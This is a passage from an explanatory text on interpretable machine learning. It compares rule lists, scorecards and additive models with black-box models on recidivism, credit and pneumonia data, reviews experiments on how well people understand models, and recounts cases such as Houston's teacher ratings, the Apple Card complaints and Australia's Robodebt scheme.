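The best-known evidence for Rudin's second step concerns COMPAS, a commercial product that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret and uses more than 130 factors. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, compared it with rules from their program CORELS, using records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida. A typical list was:

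1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict a new charge within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

Short lists of rules were right 66.5% of the time on people whose data was held back for testing, and COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time. An even shorter list, using only age and prior offences, did about as well. Random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees, and several other methods were not significantly more accurate.

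Predicting "no new charge" for everyone would have been right about 54% of the time, so none of these models predicts well. A simple model can more easily match the accuracy of a complex one here, because the available facts may contain little more that helps with prediction.

The result is stronger evidence against secrecy than against complexity. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and that it would probably be understandable if its owner published it. The comparison included no neural network, and the other methods ran mostly on default settings. With 6,907 people, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a one-point gap.

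A short list is also less likely to contain data-entry mistakes. If clerks enter 1% of answers incorrectly and the errors are independent, 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three answers.

Readable rules can still be unfair. The CORELS lists do not mention race, yet like COMPAS they wrongly predict a new charge more often for black people than for white people. Angelino and colleagues suggest this is because the black people in the data tended to be younger and have longer criminal records. Because people can read the rules, they can at least debate whether age and prior offences should count.

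### Proving that no better short list exists

CORELS gives each list a score, and lower is better:

score = share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

In the Florida experiment, λ was 0.005, so an extra rule was worth adding only if it reduced the error by more than half a percentage point. The program started with about 122 candidate conditions, such as "18 to 20 and male". These can form about 25 billion different lists of up to five rules.

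CORELS uses a method called branch and bound to avoid trying every possible list. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and gets 33% of cases wrong, so its score is 0.33 + 0.015 = 0.345. Another list begins with two rules that decide 80% of cases and get 34% of all cases wrong. Any further rules apply only to the remaining 20%, so they cannot correct those mistakes, and every list with this beginning must score at least 0.34 + 0.01 = 0.35. CORELS can discard all of these lists without checking them, including about 1.7 million with up to five rules.

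Two other shortcuts save much of the work. If 100 people have identical recorded facts and 40 of them faced a new charge, every list gets at least 40 of them wrong, which raises the lowest score a list can reach. If two unfinished lists contain the same conditions in a different order, only the better one needs to be extended.

The proof is complete when no unfinished list could lead to a better one than the best found so far. For the Florida data, CORELS examined about 28 million unfinished lists, which would take about 36 seconds on a laptop. It usually found the best list within seconds and spent most of the time proving that no other list was better.

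The proof covers only the training data, the candidate conditions and the chosen λ. A list with conditions that combine three facts might do better, as might another kind of model, and the best list for past cases may not be the best for new ones. Angelino and colleagues also warn that CORELS may not finish its proof when the data contains many relevant, highly correlated facts.

Researchers apply the same idea to decision trees. Ordinary programs such as C4.5 choose one test at a time and do not go back to look for a better combination. Suppose that borrowers default when exactly one of two unrelated facts holds, and each fact is true of half the borrowers. Neither fact predicts default alone, so such a program finds no useful first test, but a search over whole trees would find a tree with three tests that makes no mistakes. The search can also discard an unfinished tree when its finished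 branches already make too many mistakes, because growing the rest of the tree cannot correct them. However, there are many more possible trees than lists to search.

Rudin writes that the older decision-tree programs might use 200 conditions where five would be equally accurate. But optimisation does not guarantee a large gain. She mentions that one company's optimised trees, reported in 2017, were often no better than those from CART, a program from 1984.

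RiskSLIM, a program Rudin helped develop, uses a similar search to build scorecards, choosing the best whole-number points between −10 and 10. One of its scorecards uses five items, each worth 1 or −1, to predict rearrest within three years. A total of 1 means a predicted risk of 50%, and a total of 2 means 73.1%.

### Additive models and the FICO challenge

An additive model is more flexible than a scorecard but still readable. It has a separate curve for each input and adds up their values:

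score = b + f₁(late payments) + f₂(debt) + f₃(credit history)

A hypothetical lender's model starts at b = −2.0. An applicant's one late payment adds 0.9, debt at 45% of income adds 0.7, and a one-year credit history adds 0.4. The total is 0, which the logistic function turns into a 50% risk of default. Anyone can plot the curve for each of the three inputs and see how much each contributed. The curves can bend, so a second late payment might add only 0.3.

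A purely additive model cannot represent interactions, such as a short credit history that matters for a forty-year-old but not for a twenty-year-old. Some versions therefore add a few tables that each combine two inputs.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO asked contest entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. A team that included Rudin submitted an additive model instead and won the FICO Recognition Prize. Rudin reports that readable models performed as well as black boxes on the contest's data. The result is directly relevant to lending, but it comes from one data set and was reported by a member of the winning team.

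### Larger and newer comparisons

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader test, comparing 16 kinds of model on 51 data sets, including four about credit. The only additive model was the Explainable Boosting Machine, which builds its curves from many small decision trees. The strongest tree-based competitors were boosted trees. These also add up many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, but they can combine many inputs in ways that are hard to follow.

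The table shows results after the researchers tuned each kind of model and combined its best versions:

| Model | Elo rating | Average reduction in error by switching to the best model for each data set |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, a neural network | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | 1532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost, boosted trees | 1489 | 7.6% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | 1201 | 14.9% |
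| Linear models | 919 | 30.6% |

The Elo rating, borrowed from chess, measures how often one model beats another. LightGBM's lead of 240 points over the additive model means that it should win on about 80% of data sets. But those wins could all be narrow, so the last column is a better measure of the size of the gap.

For yes/no questions, that column uses AUC. In lending, AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repays, and the error is 1 − AUC. If an additive model has an AUC of 0.80, reducing its error by 14.4% would raise the AUC to 0.829. Some readable models are therefore less accurate than black boxes, and for plain linear models the difference can be large. The benchmark did not include rule lists, small optimal trees or scorecards.

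Combining several versions of a model also makes it harder to read, so a lender that wanted a single set of curves might get slightly lower accuracy than the table shows. But Erickson and colleagues used the data sets largely unchanged, without designing better inputs, so the benchmark omits the gains that Rudin attributes to reading a model and improving the data.

Since 2025, tabular foundation models have raised the standard for accuracy. Developers train such a model once, on a huge number of tables. A lender, for example, can then give it the records and outcomes of past applicants, along with a new applicant's record, and get a prediction without training its own model. TabPFNv2 led TabArena's comparison on small data sets by a wide margin.

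Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a successor that outperforms every other model on TabArena, including tuned boosted trees. On 13 data sets with up to a million rows, it also outperformed boosted trees tuned for eight hours. A version that does more computation for each prediction leads every model outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about three times out of four. Additive models were already behind boosted trees, so they are even further behind TabPFN-3.

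A model such as TabPFN-3 is also harder to explain. Its final step is easy to read because it predicts a weighted average of past outcomes, with more weight on applicants it treats as similar to the new one. A lender could list the past applicants with the most weight, but the reasons for those weights lie in a network with 53 million parameters.

Foundation models can also produce readable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, which takes a table of data and produces the curves of an additive model in one step. A lender could then make decisions using only the curves.

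### One percentage point of accuracy

Foundation models can be only slightly more accurate than boosted trees. *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) tested foundation models older than TabPFN-3 on four data sets. They typically beat tuned boosted trees by less than one percentage point, and on one data set a foundation model was 1.7 points worse.

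A lender with 100,000 applicants would make 1,000 more wrong decisions if it used a symbolic model that was one percentage point less accurate than a neural network. If all of them were denials, 1,000 people who would have repaid would not get a loan. If all were approvals and each default cost $5,000, the lender would lose $5 million. Keeping the network would avoid these errors, but a surrogate model used to explain it with 95% fidelity would predict a different decision from the network's for 5,000 applicants.

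Small studies can't settle whether there is a small accuracy gap between symbolic models and black boxes. If a model is right about 80% of 1,000 test cases, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. A study of that size can find "no significant difference" even when the gap would affect thousands of a large lender's applicants. With 100,000 test cases, the margin shrinks to about 0.25 percentage points.

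A benchmark gap may also change once a model is in use. TabArena includes only data for which random test cases make sense, but a lender's next applicants may face a recession that its past applicants did not. On patients with unusual measurements, NeuroRule's short rules were often more accurate than the network they copied. But complicated models sometimes keep their advantage when conditions change. In four of Prior Labs' tests, models learned from past data and predicted later data, and TabPFN-3 still outperformed boosted trees.

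### Images, speech and text

Rule lists and scorecards that work directly on pixels, sound waves or words are far less accurate than modern neural networks. Rudin accepts that deep networks have a major advantage in computer vision, and argues for making them partly readable. One design identifies a bird's species by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, such as a typical sparrow's head or throat, and adding up the similarities. Rudin reports that networks built this way are about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from.

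People can see which parts the network compared and how much each comparison counted. They cannot follow how it calculated the similarity between two throats, because it uses an ordinary deep network for that, so the model has a readable last step but is not symbolic.

### Is tested reliability enough?

Giving up an opaque model can do harm when that model is more accurate. The philosopher Alex John London makes this objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), arguing that medicine often has stronger evidence that a treatment works than of why it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. On this view, hospitals should require careful testing of an AI system for a specific use, and should not sacrifice accuracy for an explanation.

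Rudin's main answer is that choosing between accuracy and interpretability is often unnecessary. In *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019), Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin describe a conference audience that had to choose between a human surgeon with a 15% risk of killing the patient and an opaque robot surgeon with a 2% risk. Almost everyone chose the robot. Rudin and Radin object that nobody had shown why the robot had to be opaque.

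This answer works only where a readable model is equally accurate, and current benchmarks make that harder to assume. A second answer is that good test results are reassuring only if future cases resemble the test cases. This applies even where the readable model is less accurate. Rudin cites a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine and not the patient's condition. The network could have been much less accurate at a hospital with different equipment. Rudin thinks a readable model would have exposed the problem, but adds that even an explanation of the black box would have too, which weakens the example as a case against explanations.

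London's comparison with drugs fits medical imaging better than lending. A hospital can follow up with patients whether a model classifies them as sick or healthy, but a lender cannot check its denials unless it also lends to some applicants the model rejects.

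## Experiments on whether people understand symbolic models better

People can find a fault like the X-ray network's reliance on the word "portable" in a readable model only if they read the model and understand it. Understanding can mean several things. A loan officer who learns the rule "deny if at least 2 of 3 facts hold" may correctly predict its answer for the next applicant but fail to notice that a recorded late payment was the bank's own mistake. The rule may or may not help the officer choose better borrowers, and the officer may feel sure of understanding it either way. Researchers have measured all four outcomes in controlled experiments, and a good result on one often doesn't come with a good result on another.

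### Predicting what a model will do

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues compared how well inexperienced users understood several symbolic forms. A decision table lists combinations of facts with the outcome for each, like the table of eight applicants for the credit neuron. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) report that Huysmans's participants preferred decision tables for credit scoring and answered more accurately with them. The 2019 paper also cites a 1992 study in which people preferred trees to tables for games, so the best form may depend on the task.

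In the 2011 study, participants given larger models answered less accurately, more slowly and with less confidence. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz et al., 2018) notes that this pattern was weaker in parts of the study. It adds that the study did not report what participants knew about the subject, so unfamiliarity may have caused some of the difficulty.

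Lage and colleagues tested which kinds of complexity slow readers down. They recruited 900 online workers and analysed the answers of 367, excluding the others mainly for failing practice questions. The rules concerned the food or medicines of imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. A typical line had conditions on the left, such as "rainy and grumpy or calm", and kinds of food on the right. With the rules in front of them, participants chose a suitable food, checked a suggested one, or worked out whether changing one fact would make a suggestion right or wrong.

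The table shows how much longer a correct answer took. The ranges cover the food and medicine versions.

| Change to the rules | Extra time per question |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0–1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each conclusion | 1.6–2.4 seconds |
| One more intermediate concept | 5.9–6.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9–1.9 seconds (possibly chance) |

An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that several rules use, such as "grumpy or tired". The rules can name it once, say as "bad mood", or spell it out each time. Lage and colleagues expected names to help, but people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled the concepts out. This is a problem for attempts to keep the rules for deep networks short by naming intermediate concepts. In the earlier four-layer example, 39 of the 40 M-of-N rules defined such concepts.

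Familiar concepts may help people more than concepts about imaginary aliens. Defining "great-grandparent" with only "mother" and "father" takes eight rules, one for each possible line of descent. With "parent" as an intermediate concept, it takes three. Lage and colleagues cite an experiment with logic programs in which people were sometimes faster when they recognised the concepts.

None of these changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty probably made them slower instead. The type of question did affect accuracy. In the experiment on size, the odds of a correct answer were about 4 to 5.5 times lower when participants answered questions about a changed fact than when they chose a suitable food. A denied applicant who wants to know whether paying off a debt would help is asking this harder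 kind of question.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested how seeing a model's weights affects the people using it. In four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two inputs or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its output. The two-input model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed starting amount. Both models gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

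In two of the experiments, people guessed the model's predicted price before they saw it. Those who could see the two-input model's weights guessed most accurately, followed by people who saw no weights, and then by those who could see all eight weights.

### Noticing a model's mistakes

The same experiments included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it unreasonably high, adding $1.05 million for the bathrooms alone. In three of the four experiments, people who saw the model's weights stayed closer to this price than people who saw only its output, which suggests that seeing the weights did not help them notice the mistake.

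Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. The difference did not appear in the third experiment, in which people estimated every price before they saw the model. In the fourth, it essentially disappeared when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual. A lender could likewise ask loan officers for their own judgement before showing them a score, and flag unusual applicants.

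The visible weights did help the researchers, who designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They write that finding such a case would have been harder with a black box. An auditor can look for suspicious weights and invent cases to test them, but a person who handles one case after another has less reason to question the weights and may overlook what is unusual about a case.

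Professional training doesn't prevent these mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 machine learning practitioners examine a model that predicted whether someone had a high income. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. Six participants used an additive model, whose curves they could inspect directly. The other five used boosted trees with SHAP, a feature attribution method that divides a model's output for one case among its inputs.

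Only four of the 11 noticed the problem with age, and participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the jump at 38, could not explain it, and concluded that it "makes sense" because the chart showed it so clearly.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Those given the additive model read the charts more accurately and with less mental effort than those given SHAP, although the two models predicted about equally well. This supports Rudin's preference for inherently interpretable models over explained black boxes. But the two tools drew different charts, which may explain part of the gap.

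Even so, few participants understood the charts well. For any type of chart, at most 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores meant, and about half did not understand them at all. The researchers rearranged the labels for some participants so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but rated it about as ready for use as the others did. About two-thirds of all participants leaned towards using the model. Kaur et al. (2024) report that several studies of practitioners and ordinary users have found similar misuse and excessive trust.

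### Making better decisions

A model can help people make better decisions even if they don't understand it. On ordinary apartments, participants with any version of the pricing model made smaller errors than participants without one. Seeing the weights of the two-input model did not clearly reduce errors further, and participants who saw eight weights did somewhat worse than the other participants with a model. On average, people would have done better by accepting the model's price unchanged. In this task, the benefit came from the model's accuracy, as we would expect from London's argument about medicine.

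But when the model overpriced a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, people without a model made better estimates than people with one, and those who saw the model's weights did worst. A lender that relies on an officer to catch the model's mistakes can't assume that showing the officer a readable model will be enough.

People may also learn something from a readable model that they can use later without it. The computer scientist Donald Michie proposed an "ultra-strong" standard for machine learning, which requires that people perform the task measurably better after studying what a program has learned. In 2018, Stephen Muggleton's group at Imperial College London reported the first demonstration. People classified new cases better after reading rules that a program had learned from examples than after studying the examples alone. Researchers sought a similar effect without written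 rules in the AlphaZero study with grandmasters.

The group's next study, *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020), found that such rules can also do harm. It used a disguised version of noughts and crosses in which players claim territories on three islands. A program learned rules for winning, and the researchers turned these into text and pictures. The rules refer to pairs. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty. To win in two moves, a player should make a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. The opponent can block only one of them. To win in three moves, a player should make one pair, which the opponent has to block, and reach a position where the two-move rule applies.

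Three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effect, partly because many adults already played well. For the island game, the researchers analysed 58 online workers whose starting scores were neither very high nor very low. Half studied positions with explanations, and half studied similar positions with only the correct answers. The explanations improved performance on two-move wins but not on one-move wins. If the explanations had no effect, a difference as large as the one on two-move wins would arise about 3% of the time. This is modest evidence because the researchers compared several types of position. They also report that people given overly complex rules played significantly worse than people who had taught themselves.

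Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window", which has two limits:

- If the program had to choose its rules from too large a range of possible rules, people cannot absorb them, and studying them does harm.
- If applying the rules takes as much mental work as solving the problem from scratch, they bring no benefit.

The researchers estimate mental work by counting the symbols a person must deal with at each step. A board with nine places counts as 10 symbols, and finding one legal move counts as 34. Counting pairs takes less work because the player doesn't have to imagine every possible reply. By this measure, a rule's form matters as well as its length, because a short rule can require a long calculation.

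Rules may also be easier to learn in stages. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) found that people understood some tasks better after learning a simpler one first. Explanations of one task sometimes also helped people understand the next.

### Feeling that one understands

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested designers' common assumption that people find short rules more convincing. They showed online workers pairs of machine-learned rules, one short and one longer, that applied to about the same number of cases, and asked which was more plausible. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible by its smell alone. The longer rule required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores.

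In 1,002 judgements, 258 people tended to find longer rules more plausible when the rules were about mushrooms or the quality of life in cities. The correlation between length and plausibility was 0.37 for mushrooms and 0.20 for cities, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Length made no clear difference for rules about traffic accidents or films.

Some of this preference may come from a misunderstanding of "and". In a rule, "A and B" covers only cases where both hold, but an invitation to "friends and colleagues" also covers people who are only one of the two. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with a group that had to pass test questions about the meaning of "and". The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and weakened to 0.28 for mushrooms. Adding these questions raised the share of people who failed the entry quiz from 11% to 31% for cities and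 from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. A lender that sends customers a rule containing "and" should therefore expect some of them to misread it.

Experts can also find short rules unconvincing. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 1993 study in which doctors rejected rules from a decision tree as too short and preferred explanations that listed the weight of every fact for and against a diagnosis. In another study, 100 students found larger models easier to understand in subjects they could be expected to know, and smaller models easier in other subjects.

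Asking people whether they understand a model is a poor substitute for testing them. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, the correlation between confidence and accuracy in reading the charts was 0.49, so confidence explained only about a quarter of the variation in accuracy. People can also trust a system too much. In a study of systems that help doctors make decisions, cited by Lage and colleagues, very detailed explanations increased trust but also led users to rely on the system too much. Short or missing explanations prevented the overreliance but reduced trust.

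### How large a readable model can be

Most participants in these experiments were online workers doing short tasks. They had little to lose from a mistake and no time to get used to a model. A loan officer might use the same scorecard for years and learn its weaknesses, or stop thinking about it. A denied applicant may see only one explanation but have a strong reason to study it. The experiments don't show how well either would understand a model.

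These experiments also do not test rule extraction directly. Lage and colleagues wrote their rules by hand. The black box in the apartment study was a simple formula with its weights hidden, and the study by Kaur and colleagues used boosted trees. A direct test would give one group rules extracted from a neural network and another group only the network's answers, then ask both to predict what the network would do in new cases. The test would need to include cases where the rules and the network disagree, because people who understood the rules perfectly would get those wrong.

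Discussions of model size often start from the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. An early program for chess endgames, for example, limited each of its definitions to between five and nine clauses. Huysmans and colleagues suggested that models lose their practical value above a certain size. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that *What makes classification trees comprehensible*, a 2016 study by Piltaver and others, found a clear link between complexity and comprehension in decision trees.

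The experiments do not support seven as a general limit. Lage and colleagues tested people who had passed the practice questions and could look at the rules while answering, and found no significant loss of accuracy with up to ten lines of rules or up to five intermediate concepts. If there is a sharp limit for such rules, it is beyond what they tested. The three-rule lists for predicting reoffending are well within the tested range, but NeuroRule's longer heart disease rules, which have 132 conditions, are far outside it.

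The limit seems to be lower when people have to combine several weights in their heads. They did this well with two inputs and badly with eight, so the limit for a short task is probably between those numbers. It may also depend on which inputs the model uses. The eight-input model subtracted money for each extra room to compensate for counting bedrooms and bathrooms separately. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that this confused people. A scorecard with small whole-number points might still be usable with more inputs, because adding points is much easier than multiplying square feet by dollars.

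## Case reports from hospitals, schools, banks and welfare offices

Patients, teachers, borrowers and welfare recipients have far more to lose from a model's mistake than the participants in those experiments did. Researchers, courts and regulators have documented a few cases in enough detail to show what went wrong and how people found out.

### Pneumonia patients and the asthma rule

In the 1990s, a project based in Pittsburgh tried to predict which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 hospital patients and tested them on 4,352 others for *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997). About 11% of the patients died. The models included a neural network with about 600 weights, a program that learned rules, and logistic regression, which amounts to a single neuron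 with a logistic output.

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule learner, which first generated a large pool of if-then rules, such as "if the patient is under 23 and the oxygen pressure in the blood is above 47.5, predict low risk". It then chose a subset of the rules, weighting a death among "low-risk" patients up to 80 times as heavily as a false alarm. The chosen rules voted on each patient. The rule sets in the 1997 study contained between 90 and 427 rules.

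One rule the program learned was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that this pattern was real in the data, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. Without hospital treatment, their risk would be much higher than average, so a hospital that followed the rule would have sent home some of the patients who most needed to be admitted.

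An accuracy test could not have caught this error. Suppose 1,000 patients with asthma all get intensive care and 50 of them die. A model that predicts a 5% risk of death for them is accurate on both the training and test patients, because both groups got the same care. If the hospital sent such patients home, perhaps 20% would die, but the records include no asthma patients who were sent home. A model that predicted 20% would be safer to use but would score worse on the test.

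The researchers had acknowledged that their data covered only people in hospital, so they had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Cooper and colleagues noted that randomly assigning patients to home or hospital in a trial would be unethical. The asthma rule let doctors see a specific case where the assumption was false.

According to Caruana and colleagues, the project considered the neural networks too risky for patients and went ahead with logistic regression. The team assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. It could have fixed this, for example by retraining without the asthma patients, but nobody knew what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also got especially aggressive treatment, a network might have rated them as low-risk. The logistic regression had the same fault with asthma,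 but the team could correct it by changing a single weight.

Neither 1990s paper includes the asthma rule, so what we know about the decision comes from later accounts by Caruana, who worked on the project. The pattern is better documented, because the 2015 study found it again in the records of the same 14,199 patients.

### How much accuracy the hospital gave up

People who retell this case often cite a large gap in accuracy. Caruana and colleagues give an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression on one of the project's two data sets. AUC here measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. The figures match those in Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, where a "dire outcome" meant death, a severe complication or certain admissions to intensive care:

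| Model | AUC with 1,200 training patients | AUC with 1,601 training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Best neural network | 0.866 | 0.863 |
| Rule learner | 0.823 | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 0.828 | 0.774 |

Logistic regression got worse when it had more data, possibly because of how the researchers chose its inputs. With 1,200 patients, the network's lead over logistic regression was 0.04 instead of 0.09. The rule learner's final score was not significantly lower than the network's. On the other data set, which had 14,199 patients, Caruana and colleagues put the network's lead over logistic regression at only about 0.02.

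The 2005 study estimated that using the network's predictions could save American hospitals about $1.5 billion a year. Of 686 test patients, 394 would have gone home based on those predictions, while 280 actually did. Five people in each group had a dire outcome. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and the estimate assumes that they would have done equally well at home, an assumption that fails for patients with asthma.

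Caruana and colleagues then trained an additive model on the larger data set. It had a curve for each of 46 inputs and a table for each of ten pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, so it was readable without being less accurate.

The model again showed asthma lowering the risk. It also showed lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too get earlier or more aggressive care. According to a later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s rule learner that exposed the asthma problem had found no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody suspected these other effects at the time.

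An expert can repair such a model by flattening the asthma curve to zero or redrawing it. Setting it to zero removes the false reassurance but treats asthma as harmless. The correct value is higher, but doctors can't estimate it from these records and have to supply it themselves. They also have to recognise which curves are wrong. Caruana and colleagues warn against interpreting the curves as causal. A small jump in risk at age 67, for example, could reflect retirement, a change of insurance or chance.

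### Houston teachers and a secret formula

From 2011, Houston's school district rated teachers partly by how much their students' test scores improved. A private company, SAS, calculated the ratings with its own software. It compared the progress of a teacher's students with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the difference was. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. If the standard error was 1.5, a teacher whose students fell 3.1 points short of average progress would get −2.07 and be placed in the lowest category, while a shortfall of 3.0 points would give −2.0, just enough to avoid it.

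The district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. A teachers' union and nine teachers sued. In May 2017 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion*, allowed one of their claims to proceed, that the district violated the teachers' right to due process because they could not check the scores that threatened their jobs.

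SAS treated its software as a trade secret and withheld it from both the district and the teachers. The district did not audit the scores and admitted that mistakes could happen. The judge compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory's samples were destroyed. An appeals court had ruled that the controllers were entitled to test the samples themselves. The judge did not order SAS to reveal its secrets, but concluded that if a public employer's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the employer's policy.

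Secrecy was only one obstacle to checking the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher and still could not reproduce them. Each score also depended on other teachers' scores, so correcting one meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's. Even if SAS had published a one-page formula, a teacher would have needed the data behind all the scores to use it. The last step, dividing one number by another, was easy to understand, but that did not help a teacher who could not check either number.

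This makes the Houston case weak evidence about neural networks. The opinion concerns a statistical model, and nothing in it suggests that the model's form was the main problem. As with COMPAS, experts might have understood the model, but its owner kept it secret.

The judge also treated whether a score was calculated correctly as a separate question from whether it measured teaching well. He let only the claim about checking the calculation proceed. He rejected the argument that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way to judge teachers, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". Publishing the full formula could therefore have resolved the due-process claim even if the formula rated teachers inaccurately.

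The parties settled the case before a final judgment, as Education Week (2017) reported that October. The teachers' union AFT announced that the district had agreed to restrict its use of such scores, set up a panel on teacher appraisal and pay $237,000 towards legal costs.

### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his limit on Apple's new credit card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar difference between his limit and his wife's. The entrepreneur blamed a "black box" algorithm, and a customer service agent could not explain the result. Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions, raised both women's limits within days.

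The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and found no unlawful discrimination. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. For each person who had complained to the department, the bank could also identify the factors behind its decision, such as credit score, debt, income or missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for instance because only one was named on the mortgage.

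The regulator did find poor customer service and a lack of transparency. Customers could learn little about why they received their credit terms and at first had to wait six months to appeal. The law required reasons only for a denial, so the bank did not owe an explanation to someone who received a low limit. The bank dropped the waiting period after the complaints. Apple and the bank later published more about how they set credit terms and started a programme to help rejected applicants qualify.

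Suspicion of bias spread even though the bank could give reasons when the regulator asked. Better explanations might have prevented some of it. But the report doesn't describe the model or how the bank worked out which factors led to each decision, so readers can't tell whether the stated factors mattered most. A regulator can accept an explanation because every factor in it is lawful and consistent with the bank's policy, even if the explanation leaves out part of the calculation.

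The regulator tested for discrimination using regression, which compares people after allowing for differences in their recorded credit characteristics. Its finding is therefore narrower than a finding that the card treated women and men equally. If women have shorter credit histories on average because banks once refused to lend to them independently, they can get lower limits on average even when the regression finds no difference between similar applicants. The regulator called unequal access to credit a systemic problem and said its findings did not prove otherwise.

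### Robodebt: a readable rule that was wrong

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used no neural network. Its central rule was easy to explain. It divided the yearly income in a person's tax office records by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. The government used these figures to decide whether people had been overpaid welfare.

The rule works for someone with a steady income but fails for someone who works only part of the year, because benefits depend on income in each fortnight. A simplified example is a benefit of A$500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, has no income for 13 fortnights and correctly receives the full benefit.

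| | Actual figures while unemployed | Figures under the averaging rule |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 − 0.5 × A$900 = A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |

The rule gives her a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing. To disprove it, she would have to find payslips that might be several years old. Before the scheme, officials normally contacted employers when tax and welfare records did not match. Under Robodebt, recipients had to provide the evidence themselves, and if they did not supply fortnightly figures, the scheme could raise a debt based on their average income.

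Critics publicly explained the fault within months of the scheme's full launch in 2016. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not easily learn of the ruling. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded in a Federal Court case that a debt based on averaging was not valid.

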